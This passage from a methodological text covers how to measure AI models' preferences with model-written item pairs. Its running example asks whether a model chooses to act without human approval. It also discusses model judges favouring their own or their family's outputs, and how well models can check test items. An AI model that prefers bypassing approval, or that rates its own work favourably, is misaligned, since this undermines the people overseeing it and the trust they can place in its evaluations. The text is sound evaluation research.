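| Without approval, by a model | With approval, by a model | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Without approval, by a person | With approval, by a model | 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6 | 0.35 |
| Either content, by a model | The same content, by a person | 1.0 | 0.73 |

A researcher who ran only the comparison in the top row would report a strong preference for working without approval, at a rate of 0.80. With matched authors, the rate is 0.60. If a model had written the approval options and people had written the others, the rate would have been 0.35, and the target model would have seemed to prefer asking for approval.

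Together, the two mismatched comparisons can still separate the effect of content from the effect of authorship. Half the sum of their log-odds, (1.4 − 0.6)/2 = 0.4, is the effect of content, and half their difference, (1.4 + 0.6)/2 = 1.0, is the effect of authorship. The same calculation separates a preference from position bias when the researcher swaps the order of the options. It works in log-odds, where the content effect of 0.4 corresponds to a probability of about 0.60, whereas averaging the probabilities 0.80 and 0.35 gives about 0.58.

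The leisure experiment has two of the four cells, leisure questions by a model and ordinary questions by people. People could fill the third, leisure questions by people, by reading the same essays and writing questions from them. Wang and colleagues could also search the 34,405 cleaned Quora questions they chose from, which may already include some on subjects such as memory and attention. Llama could fill the fourth, ordinary questions by a model, by reading an ordinary answer, such as one about repairing a laptop, and writing a question for it with the same prompt and the same random style settings. This last cell would take little work and would be enough for a comparison in which a model wrote both questions. If leisure questions kept their lead in that comparison, authorship alone could not be the reason.

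A model's imitation of a person can't fill the human cells, because it is still model-written. Researchers can reasonably fill the model cells by having a model rewrite a person's text, but the choice of rewriter matters. In *Voice Under Revision*, GPT-5.4 lowered perplexity by 22.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro by only 4.5%. If predictability is part of what models favour, a light rewrite could make the effect of authorship look smaller than it would with text a model wrote from scratch. Rewriting can also change the content, so researchers have to check that the task and the approval step are still the same.

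The four cells also show whether the effect of style cancels when both options share it. If it does, the two matched comparisons should agree apart from random error, as they do in the table. Suppose instead that the log-odds are 0.1 when people wrote both options and 0.7 when a model wrote both. The average is still 0.4, but the choice rates are 0.52 and 0.67, so the researcher should report them separately. The writing model may have made the contrast between the options sharper than people did, or its style may suit one option better than the other. In either case, a test with only model-written pairs would give a choice rate of 0.67 and would not show that the rate is close to one half when people write the options.

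## Choosing which model writes and labels the items

When a researcher asks a model to write one task that needs approval and one that doesn't, that model also determines what counts as approval, how each option is labeled, and often which tasks to use. If the target model has learned the same notion of approval, the test may be circular.

### The circularity argument

The worry can be set out as two premises and a conclusion:

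- The writing model's idea of the attribute determines what the items contain and how it labels them.
- The target model shares that idea.
- So the score may record agreement between the two models rather than a preference of the target model.

Suppose the writing model produces "Make the cuts and have finance check the arithmetic" and "Make the cuts the manager has agreed". It labels the finance option as the one with approval, because someone looks at the work afterwards. Under the researcher's definition, only the manager approves anything, so the labels are reversed. Suppose also that 10 of 100 items have reversed labels, and that two target models each pick the option they treat as free of approval 75% of the time. A target that uses the writing model's definition of approval scores 0.75, while one that uses the researcher's scores 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70. Their preferences are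 equally strong, so the five-point gap comes entirely from the first target's agreement with the writing model about what counts as approval.

The first premise holds only weakly when the writing model just adds a task to a fixed template, but it holds almost completely when the model writes both options freely.

Checking whether the target shares the idea is harder. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) points out that different models have overlapping training data, so even models from rival companies may have a lot in common.

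Even if both premises hold, agreement between the models about what the items mean isn't a fault in itself, because a test works only if whoever takes it understands the items as the writer meant them. Two models can also agree on what approval is and still prefer opposite options. Agreement does harm when the shared idea differs from the researcher's definition, as with the finance check. So scores from related models can still be useful, but a consistent result on one model's items is poor evidence that the items have the right content.

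Psychologists accept a personality test because of evidence that doesn't depend on who wrote it, such as the sweating palms and friends' ratings in Cronbach and Meehl's example. People do write valid tests for other people, even though they share a language and many assumptions, but this supports using a model-written test only once someone has collected similar evidence for it, for instance labels from people or the target's behaviour with a real budget. The problem also affects people. *SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies for the claim that people tend to do better on tests they create themselves.

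The worry is not equally serious for every pairing of writer and target:

- **The same model writes and answers.** It brings the same style, the same knowledge and the same mistakes to both jobs.
- **A relative writes.** Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so they may share some of these habits.
- **The items come from the target's own outputs.** Another model may do the writing, as Llama did for the leisure questions, but the content comes from what the tested models produced when left free. A preference for such items may show only that a model's choices match its free writing. That can be worth knowing, but it is a different finding from a preference for a subject somebody else picked.

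### What happens when models take their own ability tests

Ability tests offer the clearest evidence, because their questions have right answers. Yuan and colleagues had seven models write benchmarks in mathematics and language understanding, then tested the models on these benchmarks. Since benchmarks differ in difficulty, they divided each model's score by the average score of a set of reference models. They defined self-bias as a model's relative score on its own benchmark minus its relative score on a human-written one. For example, a model that scores 66% on its own benchmark, where the reference models average 60%, has a relative score of 1.10. If its relative score on the human-written benchmark is 1.00, its self-bias is 0.10.

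The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. Yuan and colleagues also estimated three sources of it in separate experiments:

| Source of self-bias | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the key, which the model repeats when it takes the test | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Questions from areas where the model does well | 0.025 | 0.008 |
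| Wording typical of the model | 0.021 | 0.006 |

The counts for the parts add up to more than the totals, and OpenAI's o3-mini paraphrased and labelled some of the questions, which people should have done. Wrong answers in the key matter most, because a model that made an error in the key gets credit for repeating it when tested.

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) defines self-bias by rank instead. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language in languages with little written material online, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three then translated the texts into English and judged the translations. Self-bias is the rank a model gives itself minus the average rank it gets from the other two, so a negative figure means the model favours itself. Averaged over four languages, self-bias was −0.26 for Gemini, −0.29 for GPT-4.1 and −0.55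 for Claude. This was enough to change the winner, since each model came first on its own benchmark.

When an independent scoring program replaced the model judges, the figures shrank to −0.12, −0.24 and −0.09. A model therefore seems to gain some advantage just from writing the test, and judging adds to it, especially for Claude. Xu and colleagues attribute part of the writing advantage to repetitive texts, since each model uses its own narrow set of patterns in a language it handles badly. On chatbot questions in English, the bias of Gemini and Claude was close to zero. But GPT-4.1's was −0.21, almost the same as its −0.22 in Bemba, so working in English doesn't always remove the bias.

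*UniCode* (2025), a set of coding problems, provides some evidence that models don't always have an advantage on items they wrote. It used o4-mini to write its problems and, as a check, had DeepSeek-R1 write another 104. The models' relative standing hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.984. DeepSeek-R1 scored 5.0 points higher on its own problems than on o4-mini's, but GPT-5, which wrote neither set, also scored 4.8 points higher on DeepSeek-R1's problems.

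The largest source of self-bias in *SILENCER* depends on an answer key, which preference items don't have. The closest equivalent is the label that marks which option has the target attribute. A shared mistake in these labels can raise a score, as in the finance example, but only through the mislabelled items.

The other two sources apply more directly to preference items. A writing model may choose tasks that it would readily finish alone, and may word the option of finishing alone in the way it finds most natural. The effects of these sources were small in the ability tests, but this is weak reassurance because wording can change a close choice more easily than it can change an answer the model knows.

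### Measuring the own-model premium

A target model might also favour its own text more than other models favour it, which is called the own-model premium. Žatuchin estimated this premium from Laurito and colleagues' experiment, where the same five models did both the writing and the choosing.

The results for each subject form a table of five writers by five choosers. Each cell, y, is the share of trials in which the chooser picked that writer's text over the human text. Žatuchin fitted

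y = μ + writer effect + chooser effect + γ (own text only) + error

Here μ is the overall average. The writer effect is how attractive a writer's text is to all choosers, and the chooser effect is a model's general tendency to choose model-written text. The premium γ applies only to the five cells where a model judged its own text. In a complete square table, γ equals the average of those five cells minus the average of the other 20, which for products is 0.788 − 0.775 = 0.013.

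Žatuchin tested how easily chance could produce such a gap by reassigning the choosers' names in all 120 possible ways and recalculating γ each time. Pooled over products, papers and films, the observed γ was 0.019, or about two percentage points, and 17 of the 120 arrangements gave a value at least as large. The 95% interval runs from −0.008 to 0.046. The smallest premium this design would detect 80% of the time is 0.034. A premium of five points is therefore unlikely for these models, but one of two or three points is quite possible.

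More trials would not have helped much. The standard error of γ is

SE = √[(s² + p(1 − p)/n) / (k − 1)]

where k is the number of models, n is the number of trials in each cell and p is a typical share. The term s is the variation between cells that remains however many trials there are, because particular writers and choosers interact in ways the model leaves out. With Žatuchin's values of s = 0.037 and p = 0.7, the formula gives:

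| Models | Trials per cell | Trials in all | Standard error of γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 5,000 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 3,000 | 75,000 | 0.019 |
| 10 | 200 | 20,000 | 0.016 |

Doubling the number of models helps more than multiplying the trials by 15, at about a quarter of the cost. Ignoring s can also create a false finding. When Žatuchin analysed the trials individually, the pooled premium appeared to be nearly four standard errors above zero, but the cells varied about four times as much as that analysis assumed.

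The five models, which include GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all date from 2024 or earlier, so the result may not hold for current ones. Žatuchin also declares a commercial interest. The author runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and its business depends partly on whether models share the same preferences. But the counts come from Laurito and colleagues' public data, so others can repeat the calculation.

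### Studies that do find own-model and family effects

Newer models give a very different result. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question with the writers' names hidden. The paper compared the rank an answer got from its own model with its average rank from the other seven. Averaged over the models, this difference is the same contrast as γ.

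All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models ranked them, by 1.22 places on average and by 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Each place gained means beating one more of seven rivals, so 1.22 places corresponds to about 17 percentage points in paired choices, roughly nine times Žatuchin's estimate. Naming the writer of each answer reduced the effect slightly, which suggests that the models were responding to something in the answers and not to a label.

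Ansari and colleagues also found an effect of 1.27 places for models from the same developer, but that average includes each model's judgement of itself. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by crossing four families of open models so that no model judged its own text. Judges still gave answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 points more support than other judges gave the same answers.

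Their results also show that differences in answer quality can exaggerate or hide a judge's bias toward its own family in such a table. Qwen judges supported Qwen answers 16.0 points more than they supported other families' answers, while for Yi the difference was −0.4. However, Qwen's answers were the strongest in the set and Yi's were the weakest. When Awuni and colleagues kept the answers fixed and compared the judges, both families had a bias of 7.6 points.

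The same correction reduces the apparent self-preference in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026). Eleven models wrote cover letters, and nine of them scored the letters alongside the candidates' CVs. GPT-5-mini scored its own letters 0.19 above its average for all writers. But the nine evaluators together scored GPT-5-mini's letters 0.12 above average, so only about 0.07 is specific to GPT-5-mini's own scoring. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the figures are 0.22 and 0.10, which leaves about 0.12.

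An average premium can also hide opposite effects in different models. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used human ratings to control for quality and estimated own-model and family effects separately. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own. The GPT and Claude models also overrated answers from other models in their families, but the Llama and Mistral models did not.

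Some apparent self-preference is poor judgement. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) examined cases in which a model's own answer was worse than the alternative. As a control, they replaced the model's answer with another model's answer that was also worse. On one set of instructions, Llama 3.1 8B favoured its own worse answer with an average probability of 39.1%, only 6.8 points more than for the replacements. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control, and about half of the results remained statistically significant. Some of the remaining effects were large, such as 23.3 points for Llama 3.3 70B on a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

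Strong models may also favour their own answers because those answers are better, as *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found for much of the self-preference it measured. Checking for this requires a standard for which answer is better, so such checks don't carry over to preferences. Letting the judge reason for longer doesn't reliably reduce self-preference either. It reduced harmful self-preference in the 2025 paper, but *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found no reduction, and Roytburg and colleagues got mixed results.

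The result was two points for Laurito and colleagues' product descriptions and 17 points for medical answers. The age of the models may explain part of this difference, and the content probably explains part of it too. A medical answer contains the writing model's view of the right treatment, and a judge with the same view will rate it as accurate. Product descriptions leave less room for this because every writer worked from the same facts.

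Žatuchin makes a similar point about an experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which four models used either a retrieved passage or one that a model had generated. γ was 0.148, but a model's own passage restated what it would have answered anyway, so the experiment could not separate the model's preference for the text from its agreement with the content. The predictability of an answer to the judge may also matter, since the family effect in Awuni and colleagues' study fell by 61% once the analysis included it.

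For preference items, agreement on content is a more serious problem than a bias toward the writing model's prose. The prose bias largely cancels out when that model writes both options, but the effect of its idea of approval doesn't, because that idea shapes how the options differ.

None of these studies measures whether a target model scores differently on items written by a related model. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (Bosnjakovic, 2026) comes closest. It uses forced-choice items written by several models to measure 18 tendencies, four of which have no correct end. But it doesn't break down the results by writing model, so they can't show whether the effect exists. Bosnjakovic also acknowledges that the items' construct validity is not established.

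### Rotating the writing models

A researcher can measure the effect by having several models write the same test:

1. Give every writing model the same definition and the same list of tasks, so that differences between their items come from how they write the contrast.
2. Choose models from several developers and include the target models. Take at least two models from some developers, to separate own-model effects from family effects.
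3. Have each writing model produce both options of every item.
4. Hide its labels and have somebody else label the options. This can be a person, or a model from a family that neither writes nor takes the test, in line with the advice in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* to reserve one family for evaluation.
5. Give every target every set of items in both orders, and convert the choice rates to log-odds.

The same model as before then applies, with the target in place of the chooser and an extra term λ for items by a relative. Here is an invented result for four models, of which A1 and A2 come from one developer. The figures are log-odds of choosing to work without approval:

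| Items written by | Target A1 | Target A2 | Target B | Target C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| A2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Comparing the targets on one writer's items isn't enough here, because target models can differ in how often they choose to work without approval, and the test is supposed to measure that difference. Awuni and colleagues could rely on that comparison because every judge in their design had the same total support to give.

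The researcher therefore has to compare two writers as well as two targets. B scores 0.6 more than C on B's items but 0.2 less on C's items, so the ranking flips. The average of the two gaps, (0.6 − 0.2)/2 = 0.2, is the real difference in preference between B and C. Half the difference between the gaps, (0.6 + 0.2)/2 = 0.4, is the own-model effect γ.

The same calculation for A1 and A2 gives only 0.2, because each model also scores higher on the other's items. The calculation measures γ − λ, so a researcher who rotated writers within one family would underestimate the effect.

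If γ or λ is clearly above zero, the researcher should compare models by their fitted target effects, not by their scores on their own items. C has a choice rate of 0.57 on its own items but about 0.51 on the other three writers' items. If the writer effects are large but γ and λ are small, the order of the targets is fairly reliable, but the size of each preference depends on who wrote the items, so the report should give the range. If γ is close to zero, the report should also state the smallest effect the design could have detected, because four models are too few to rule out much. By Žatuchin's calculation, eight models with 200 trials per cell would detect a five-point premium 86% of the time, assuming that preference items vary between cells about as much as Laurito and colleagues' descriptions did.

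A researcher who can't fill in the full table can still pool items from several writing models. Yuan and colleagues measured a self-bias of 0.031 with three writing models and 0.008 with seven, though they also corrected the questions and answers in other ways.

Rotation can't reveal a mistake that all the models make. If every writing model and every target treats a check by the finance team as approval, the rows of the table will agree closely even though the items are wrong. To find that mistake, a person has to check the items against the researcher's definition.

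## Checking the pairs with people and with models

Someone who checks the event-budget pair against the definition has to decide whether the options differ in who makes the final decision, whether they differ in anything else, and whether the option labelled as needing no approval really needs none. No checker, human or model, can say which option the target model ought to choose. Having people pick the better option, which is a way to check the labels in a grammar test, would here reveal only their own preferences.

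Content validity is the degree to which items properly represent a construct, and researchers establish it mainly through expert judgement (*Comparing Human Expertise and Large Language Models Embeddings in Content Validity Assessment*, 2025). The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) calls such checks crucial for model-written items but rare. Perez and colleagues had crowdworkers check their items, while Rios-Sialer and colleagues checked their larger datasets with two models, one of which had written the pairs.

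*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) includes a good example of a human check. Gemini 3 turned statements from psychological questionnaires into requests for advice, each with two possible actions. Without knowing which action Gemini had intended to support the statement, three people per item said which one did, or that the two actions weren't opposed. The researchers dropped the 8% of items on which any of the three objected. Ten other people then said which action they thought was preferable, and their votes split roughly evenly between supporting and opposing actions, which shows that people can agree on what an option means and still disagree about choosing it.

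To check whether the raters were paying attention, Taubenfeld and colleagues shuffled the statements of 100 items so that they appeared with the wrong scenarios. The rejection rate rose to 87%, and the other 13% turned out to make sense by chance. The raters therefore noticed gross mismatches, but the test is weaker evidence that they would notice subtle ones. Nobody asked them whether the two actions matched in length or tone.

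### Whether models can replace human judges

Paying people to read every item is slow, so the obvious shortcut is a checking model. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, tested this on three sets of grammatical minimal pairs with published individual judgements:

| Data | Pairs | Human judgements | Pairs whose label people reject |
|---|---|---|---|
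| English (BLiMP) | 348 | About 20 people per pair chose the more natural sentence | 19 |
| Quebec French (QFrBLiMP) | 1,693 | 12 people chose the well-written sentence | 112 |
| Dutch (BLiMP-NL) | 756 | People rated single sentences from 1 to 7 | 38 |

Here, people "reject" a label if at most half of them choose the sentence marked acceptable. For Dutch, the ratings give a rough equivalent. A rejected label may still be defensible. For example, half of the English judges preferred "James is apt to flee from" to "James is pleasant to flee from", the sentence marked acceptable.

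Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna checked every pair in two ways. In one, they chose the better sentence. In the other, they rated each sentence from 1 to 5 without seeing its partner in the same batch. A model flagged a pair if it chose the wrong sentence or failed to rate the right one higher. Tang and Qu also drew panels of one, three and five people from the judges, and scored people and models alike against the remaining judges. They fixed the analysis and the criteria for success before seeing any of the models' answers. The English results were:

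| Checker | Agreement with the other judges | Share of rejected pairs found | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.869 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Three people | 0.919 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Five people | 0.934 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| Gemini, choosing | 0.953 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Claude, choosing | 0.940 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| GPT-6 Luna, choosing | 0.937 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Gemini, rating | 0.901 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
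| Claude, rating | 0.827 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| GPT-6 Luna, rating | 0.812 | 0.38 | 0.09 |

When the models chose between sentences, they agreed with the other judges more often than five people did, but they found only 9–20% of the rejected pairs. Both results are possible because rejected pairs are rare. People supported the label on 329 of the 348 pairs, so a checker that approved every pair would be right 94.5% of the time and find none of the rejected pairs.

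If 10 of 200 preference items are faulty, a checker that finds 2 of them and wrongly flags 4 sound items is right on 188 items, or 94%. A checker that finds 8 but wrongly flags 20 is right on only 178, or 89%, but it is much more useful if people can review the items it flags.

Rating sentences separately found more of the rejected pairs than choosing between the two sentences did, but also produced more false alarms. In a later test, Tang and Qu showed the models the label and asked whether native speakers would agree with it. This found 28–40% of the rejected pairs in English, which was also more than choosing found, and again produced more false alarms.

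They compared checkers by F1, which averages the share of faults found and the share of flags that are right, and is low if either is low. The best model in English, Gemini with ratings, scored 0.254, against 0.239 for one person and 0.331 for three. Their preset criterion required the best model to score clearly below three people. It scored 0.077 lower, but with only 19 rejected pairs the 95% interval ran from 0.304 below to 0.150 above, so they report a "weak pass". In French the models did better, finding 38–46% of the rejected pairs by choosing, and the best again scored between one person and three. French did not count toward the verdict under the protocol because its judges agreed too little with one another.

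### What filtering by a model does to the scores

If false alarms were random, they would waste items without affecting scores. Tang and Qu tested whether they are random by running ten open models (1.5 to 9 billion parameters) on the English and French pairs and comparing the probabilities each model gave the two sentences in a pair. Among pairs whose labels people supported, the models' accuracy averaged 18.9 points lower on pairs flagged by Gemini's ratings than on accepted pairs (95% interval 15.8 to 22.1). All ten models did worse on the flagged pairs with each of the seven checkers (three models using two methods each, plus a majority vote).

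One French pair, for example, differs in whether a painter's oils and watercolours are called "matériaux" or "médiums". The intended word was "matériaux", and 92% of the human judges chose it. All seven checkers flagged the pair, and only two of the ten tested models preferred "matériaux".

Some of the gap probably reflects ordinary difficulty, since a pair that seems odd to any judge may be hard for everyone. In a check added later, pairs flagged by one person were 13.7 points harder for the models, and pairs flagged by a majority of three people were 21.7 points harder. Pairs flagged by Gemini's ratings were 19.5 points harder, a clearly larger gap than for one person's flags but not for the majority's. Pairs flagged by models that chose between sentences were 27.5 to 32.2 points harder. The checking models' mistakes therefore do coincide with the tested models' mistakes, but human flags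 would also have produced a good part of the 18.9-point gap.

Deleting hard pairs raises the average. If a filter removes a share q of the pairs, accuracy changes by

q × (accuracy on the pairs kept − accuracy on the pairs removed)

so removing a quarter of the pairs, on which models score 20 points lower, adds 5 points. Filtering by Gemini's ratings raised accuracy by 5.6 points more than removing the same number of pairs at random. In French it removed 426 pairs, and people had supported the labels of 341 of them. It also kept 27 of the 112 pairs that people rejected. The models scored 3.4 points higher on this version than on one filtered by people. In English, where the filter removed only 31 pairs, the two versions gave the same average.

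The ranking of the models barely changed because they mostly did poorly on the same pairs. In French, nine of the ten models gained between 5.7 and 7.0 points. The other, DeepSeek-7B, gained 2.0, but it was already last and close to chance. Across the filters, at most 2 of the 45 pairs of models swapped places.

Tang and Qu then repeated the test in Dutch with the same filter, tested models and criteria. Flagged pairs were 13.4 points harder, and filtering raised scores by 1.6 points more than random removal. But filtering by people gave the same average as filtering by Gemini, and only one of the seven checkers flagged clearly harder pairs than a single person did. The Dutch data confirm that a model's flags mark pairs that are hard for other models, but they don't show that human flags do this much better.

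Tang and Qu suggest that models trained on similar text may come to treat the same sentences as unnatural, but they can't test this explanation with their data. They also didn't test large or closed models.

### What this suggests for preference items

Tang and Qu tested only grammar, so applying their results to preferences is an inference. A checking model and a target model could also understand an instruction about preferences in the same way. If people understand it differently, the checking model will tend to reject labels that people would accept and accept ones they would reject.

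Suppose people agree on which option lacks approval in each of a test's 100 items. The target model interprets 80 items as people do, and on those it picks the option without approval 75% of the time. On the other 20, it mistakes a manager's sign-off for a formality and a report sent afterwards for a request for permission, so it picks the option that people labeled as lacking approval only 25% of the time. Its overall rate of picking that option is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65. If a checking model makes the same mistakes and the researcher deletes the items it flags, the rate rises to 0.75.

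The higher score may fairly measure the target's preference as the target understands approval. But it poorly predicts how the target would treat instructions from real managers, and the filter has removed the items that would have shown the difference. In other cases, filtering could lower the score. There is also little reason to expect stable rankings, because a filter would favour some target models over others if only some of them shared the checker's reading.

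Researchers already filter in ways that carry this risk. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests whether superficial features, such as an assertive tone, sway models that judge answers. It adds such a feature by rewriting, then keeps a pair only if Gemini-2.5-Pro still prefers the answer that people preferred. The filter is meant to drop rewrites that changed an answer's quality, but it presumably also drops pairs in which the added feature swayed Gemini, which are the clearest cases of the bias.

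The problem may be milder for labels than for style. Taubenfeld and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash match target models' free answers to one of two actions, and a review of 100 cases found no errors. Deciding whether a task includes an approval step is more like that matching than like judging which French word sounds natural.

### Advice from psycholinguistics

Psycholinguists have long asked people to rate words and phrases for qualities such as familiarity and concreteness, so that they can match the materials in their experiments. Many now ask models as well. Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025), in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, report that models' familiarity ratings for English words correlated 0.8 with people's, and 0.9 after extra training on human ratings. They recommend using model ratings only to supplement human ones, and not for items that people haven't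 rated. But the last step of their own workflow is to have a model rate new words, once its ratings of other words have matched people's.

Several of their recommendations suit preference items:

- Compare the model's ratings with new human ratings, because the model may have seen published ones in training.
- Put each item in a separate query, so that earlier items can't affect the answer. Tang and Qu sent 12 at a time, and single queries might have changed their results.
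- Start with about 12 human raters and aim for a reliability of at least 0.8, on a scale where 1 means that the average rating contains no random error.

If 12 raters give a reliability of 0.6, reaching 0.8 would take 32 raters, because the Spearman–Brown formula multiplies their number by 0.8(1 − 0.6)/[0.6(1 − 0.8)] = 2.67. (Conde and colleagues get about 20 because of an arithmetic error.) Even at a reliability of 0.8, no model's ratings can be expected to correlate with the human average above √0.8, or about 0.89.

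Longer expressions are harder to rate. *Can GPT replace human raters?* (Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues, 2025) compared three GPT models with people on 687 metaphors. GPT-4o's ratings of English metaphors correlated 0.79 with people's for comprehensibility, 0.61 for familiarity and only 0.37 for how easily the metaphor evokes an image. Ratings repeated in a new session correlated 0.97 to 0.99 with the original ones, so a model can be very consistent without agreeing closely with people.

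Mangiaterra and colleagues also reanalyzed earlier experiments with the models' ratings in place of human ones. GPT-4o's familiarity ratings were about as good as human ratings at predicting how fast people responded to metaphors. But human ratings of imagery predicted a brain response that none of the models' ratings predicted. They conclude that larger models can replace or supplement human raters, and advise using them preferably for properties that depend on how often an expression occurs rather than on bodily experience.

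For preference items, model ratings therefore seem most useful for off-target properties, such as how common or formal an instruction is, once people have rated a sample. A good correlation across the whole set doesn't show that the model can find the few bad items, and neither does passing a formal test of whether a model may replace a human annotator. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) accepts a model that does at least as well as half of the annotators, with an allowance for its lower cost. *AltRA-Test* (2026) extends this to data in which different people label different items, and often needs only about 100 items. It can't detect errors that the model shares with people, and where faults are rare, a checker that approves nearly everything might pass.

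### A checking procedure

The researcher should start by reading some items, because statistics can make a broken test look convincing. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, describes a length limit that cut one writing model's answers to about two words, which made a model judge seem 32 points less accurate in Turkish than in English. The gap remained when the sample grew from 50 items to 500, and a controlled swap of the writing model seemed to explain it.

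Ballı found the fault by reading twenty texts, and recommends reading 15 to 20 from each writing model and reporting their lengths. If a share p of the items is faulty, the chance of seeing at least one in n items is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Thirteen items are enough for 99% confidence when 30% are faulty, but at the 5.5% in the English grammar pairs it takes 82. A short reading catches a broken generator, and rarer faults need a full check:

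1. **Count what a program can count.** It should catch identical options, missing text and differences in length before anyone judges meaning.
2. **Keep the judges blind.** Hide the labels, the writing model's name, the target's choices and other judges' answers. Ask in which version nobody else has to approve the cuts, and allow "both" and "neither". A warning to ignore earlier scores may not be enough. In the case that *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested, neither a warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced their influence on a model judge.
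3. **Have other judges rate each option alone.** They rate effort, formality and friendliness without seeing the other option. If the options without approval average 5.1 for friendliness and the others 4.3, the set is unbalanced even if no single pair looks wrong.
4. **Plant faulty pairs.** Swap some labels, add an extra step to one option, or make one version sound menacing. Mix these with sound versions of the same pairs, and count a fault as found only if the judge flags the faulty version and passes the sound one.
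5. **Send a model's flags to at least three people.** Delete nothing on the model's word alone, and have people read a random sample of the items it passed, since that is where missed faults will be.

The rule in step 4 comes from *EngTrace* (2025), which planted errors in solutions to engineering problems. Four model judges caught at most about a third of the errors that misstated a rule or formula, and the automatic checks caught none. Automatic checks do better when a fault breaks a rule that a program can test. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), an automatic check caught all 553 faults planted in research evidence, while model judges caught about 60%. Using both methods can catch more faults than using either alone. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), a rule-based checker found 71% of 416 planted faults, a majority of model judges found 87%, and together they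 found 97%. Planted faults may be more obvious than natural ones, so these rates may be too high for natural faults.

Human judges need checking too, because some may paste the items into a chatbot. Conde and colleagues suggest looking for people whose answers correlate more with a popular model's than with other people's.

Finally, the researcher should publish the removed items with the reason for each removal, and give the choice rate before and after. Suppose the rate is 0.70 on all 200 items and 0.75 on the 170 that remain. The 30 removed items then had a rate of (200 × 0.70 − 170 × 0.75)/30, or about 0.42. Removing 30 items at random would leave the rate near 0.70, so the filter has changed the result. If people find real faults in most of the 30 items, 0.75 is the better estimate, but if they find most of them sound, those items should go back in the test.

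## Sampling the items and computing the uncertainty

The 170 items that passed checking are a small sample of the tasks and wordings that the writing model could have produced. Running the same prompts again would give different items and a somewhat different choice rate. The margin of error has to account for this variation, but the usual formula for a percentage does so only if the choices are independent.

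### Why items count as a sample

Psycholinguists faced this problem in the 1970s. In an experiment, 40 people might read 20 nouns and 20 verbs and recognise the nouns faster. If the researcher tests the difference only against the variation among people, a significant result means that other people would probably respond the same way to these 40 words, but other nouns and verbs might give a different result.

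Clark made this argument in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973). Statisticians call a factor fixed if the researcher cares only about the levels tested, and random if those levels are a sample from a larger set. Researchers were treating people as random and words as fixed, then drawing conclusions about language in general. Clark objected that words have idiosyncrasies just as people do (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013, *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*). Psycholinguists came to expect a result to hold in two analyses, one averaged by person and one by item. In simulations by Forster and Dickinson (*More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*), either analysis alone could, in extreme cases, produce at least ten times as many false positives as intended, which would raise a 5% error rate to at least 50%.

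A preference test of a single target model has only one subject, so running the model 10,000 times is like questioning one person 10,000 times. This is not a problem if the conclusion concerns only that model, but the items are then the main thing the researcher has sampled, so the relevant analysis is by item.

### A model with random effects for items

In *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012) recommend mixed models, which are regressions with both fixed and random effects. Their models treat participants and stimuli as crossed random factors, and the paper shows that ignoring either factor causes substantial bias.

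With one target model, the crossed factors can be the scenario (the event budget, the catering contract) and the phrasing of the contrast ("yourself" against "for approval", "who signs them off" against "who files them"). For pair i, with scenario j and phrasing c, the log-odds of choosing to work without approval are

μ + s_j + w_c + u_i + (α + a_i)x

- μ is the preference in a typical scenario with a typical phrasing.
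- s_j, w_c and u_i are the amounts by which this scenario, phrasing and pair raise or lower it. Each comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and its own standard deviation: τ_s, τ_w and τ_u.
- x is 1 when the option without approval comes first and −1 when it comes second, so α is the average position bias. The term a_i lets that bias differ between pairs, as it did for Claude Opus 4.8.

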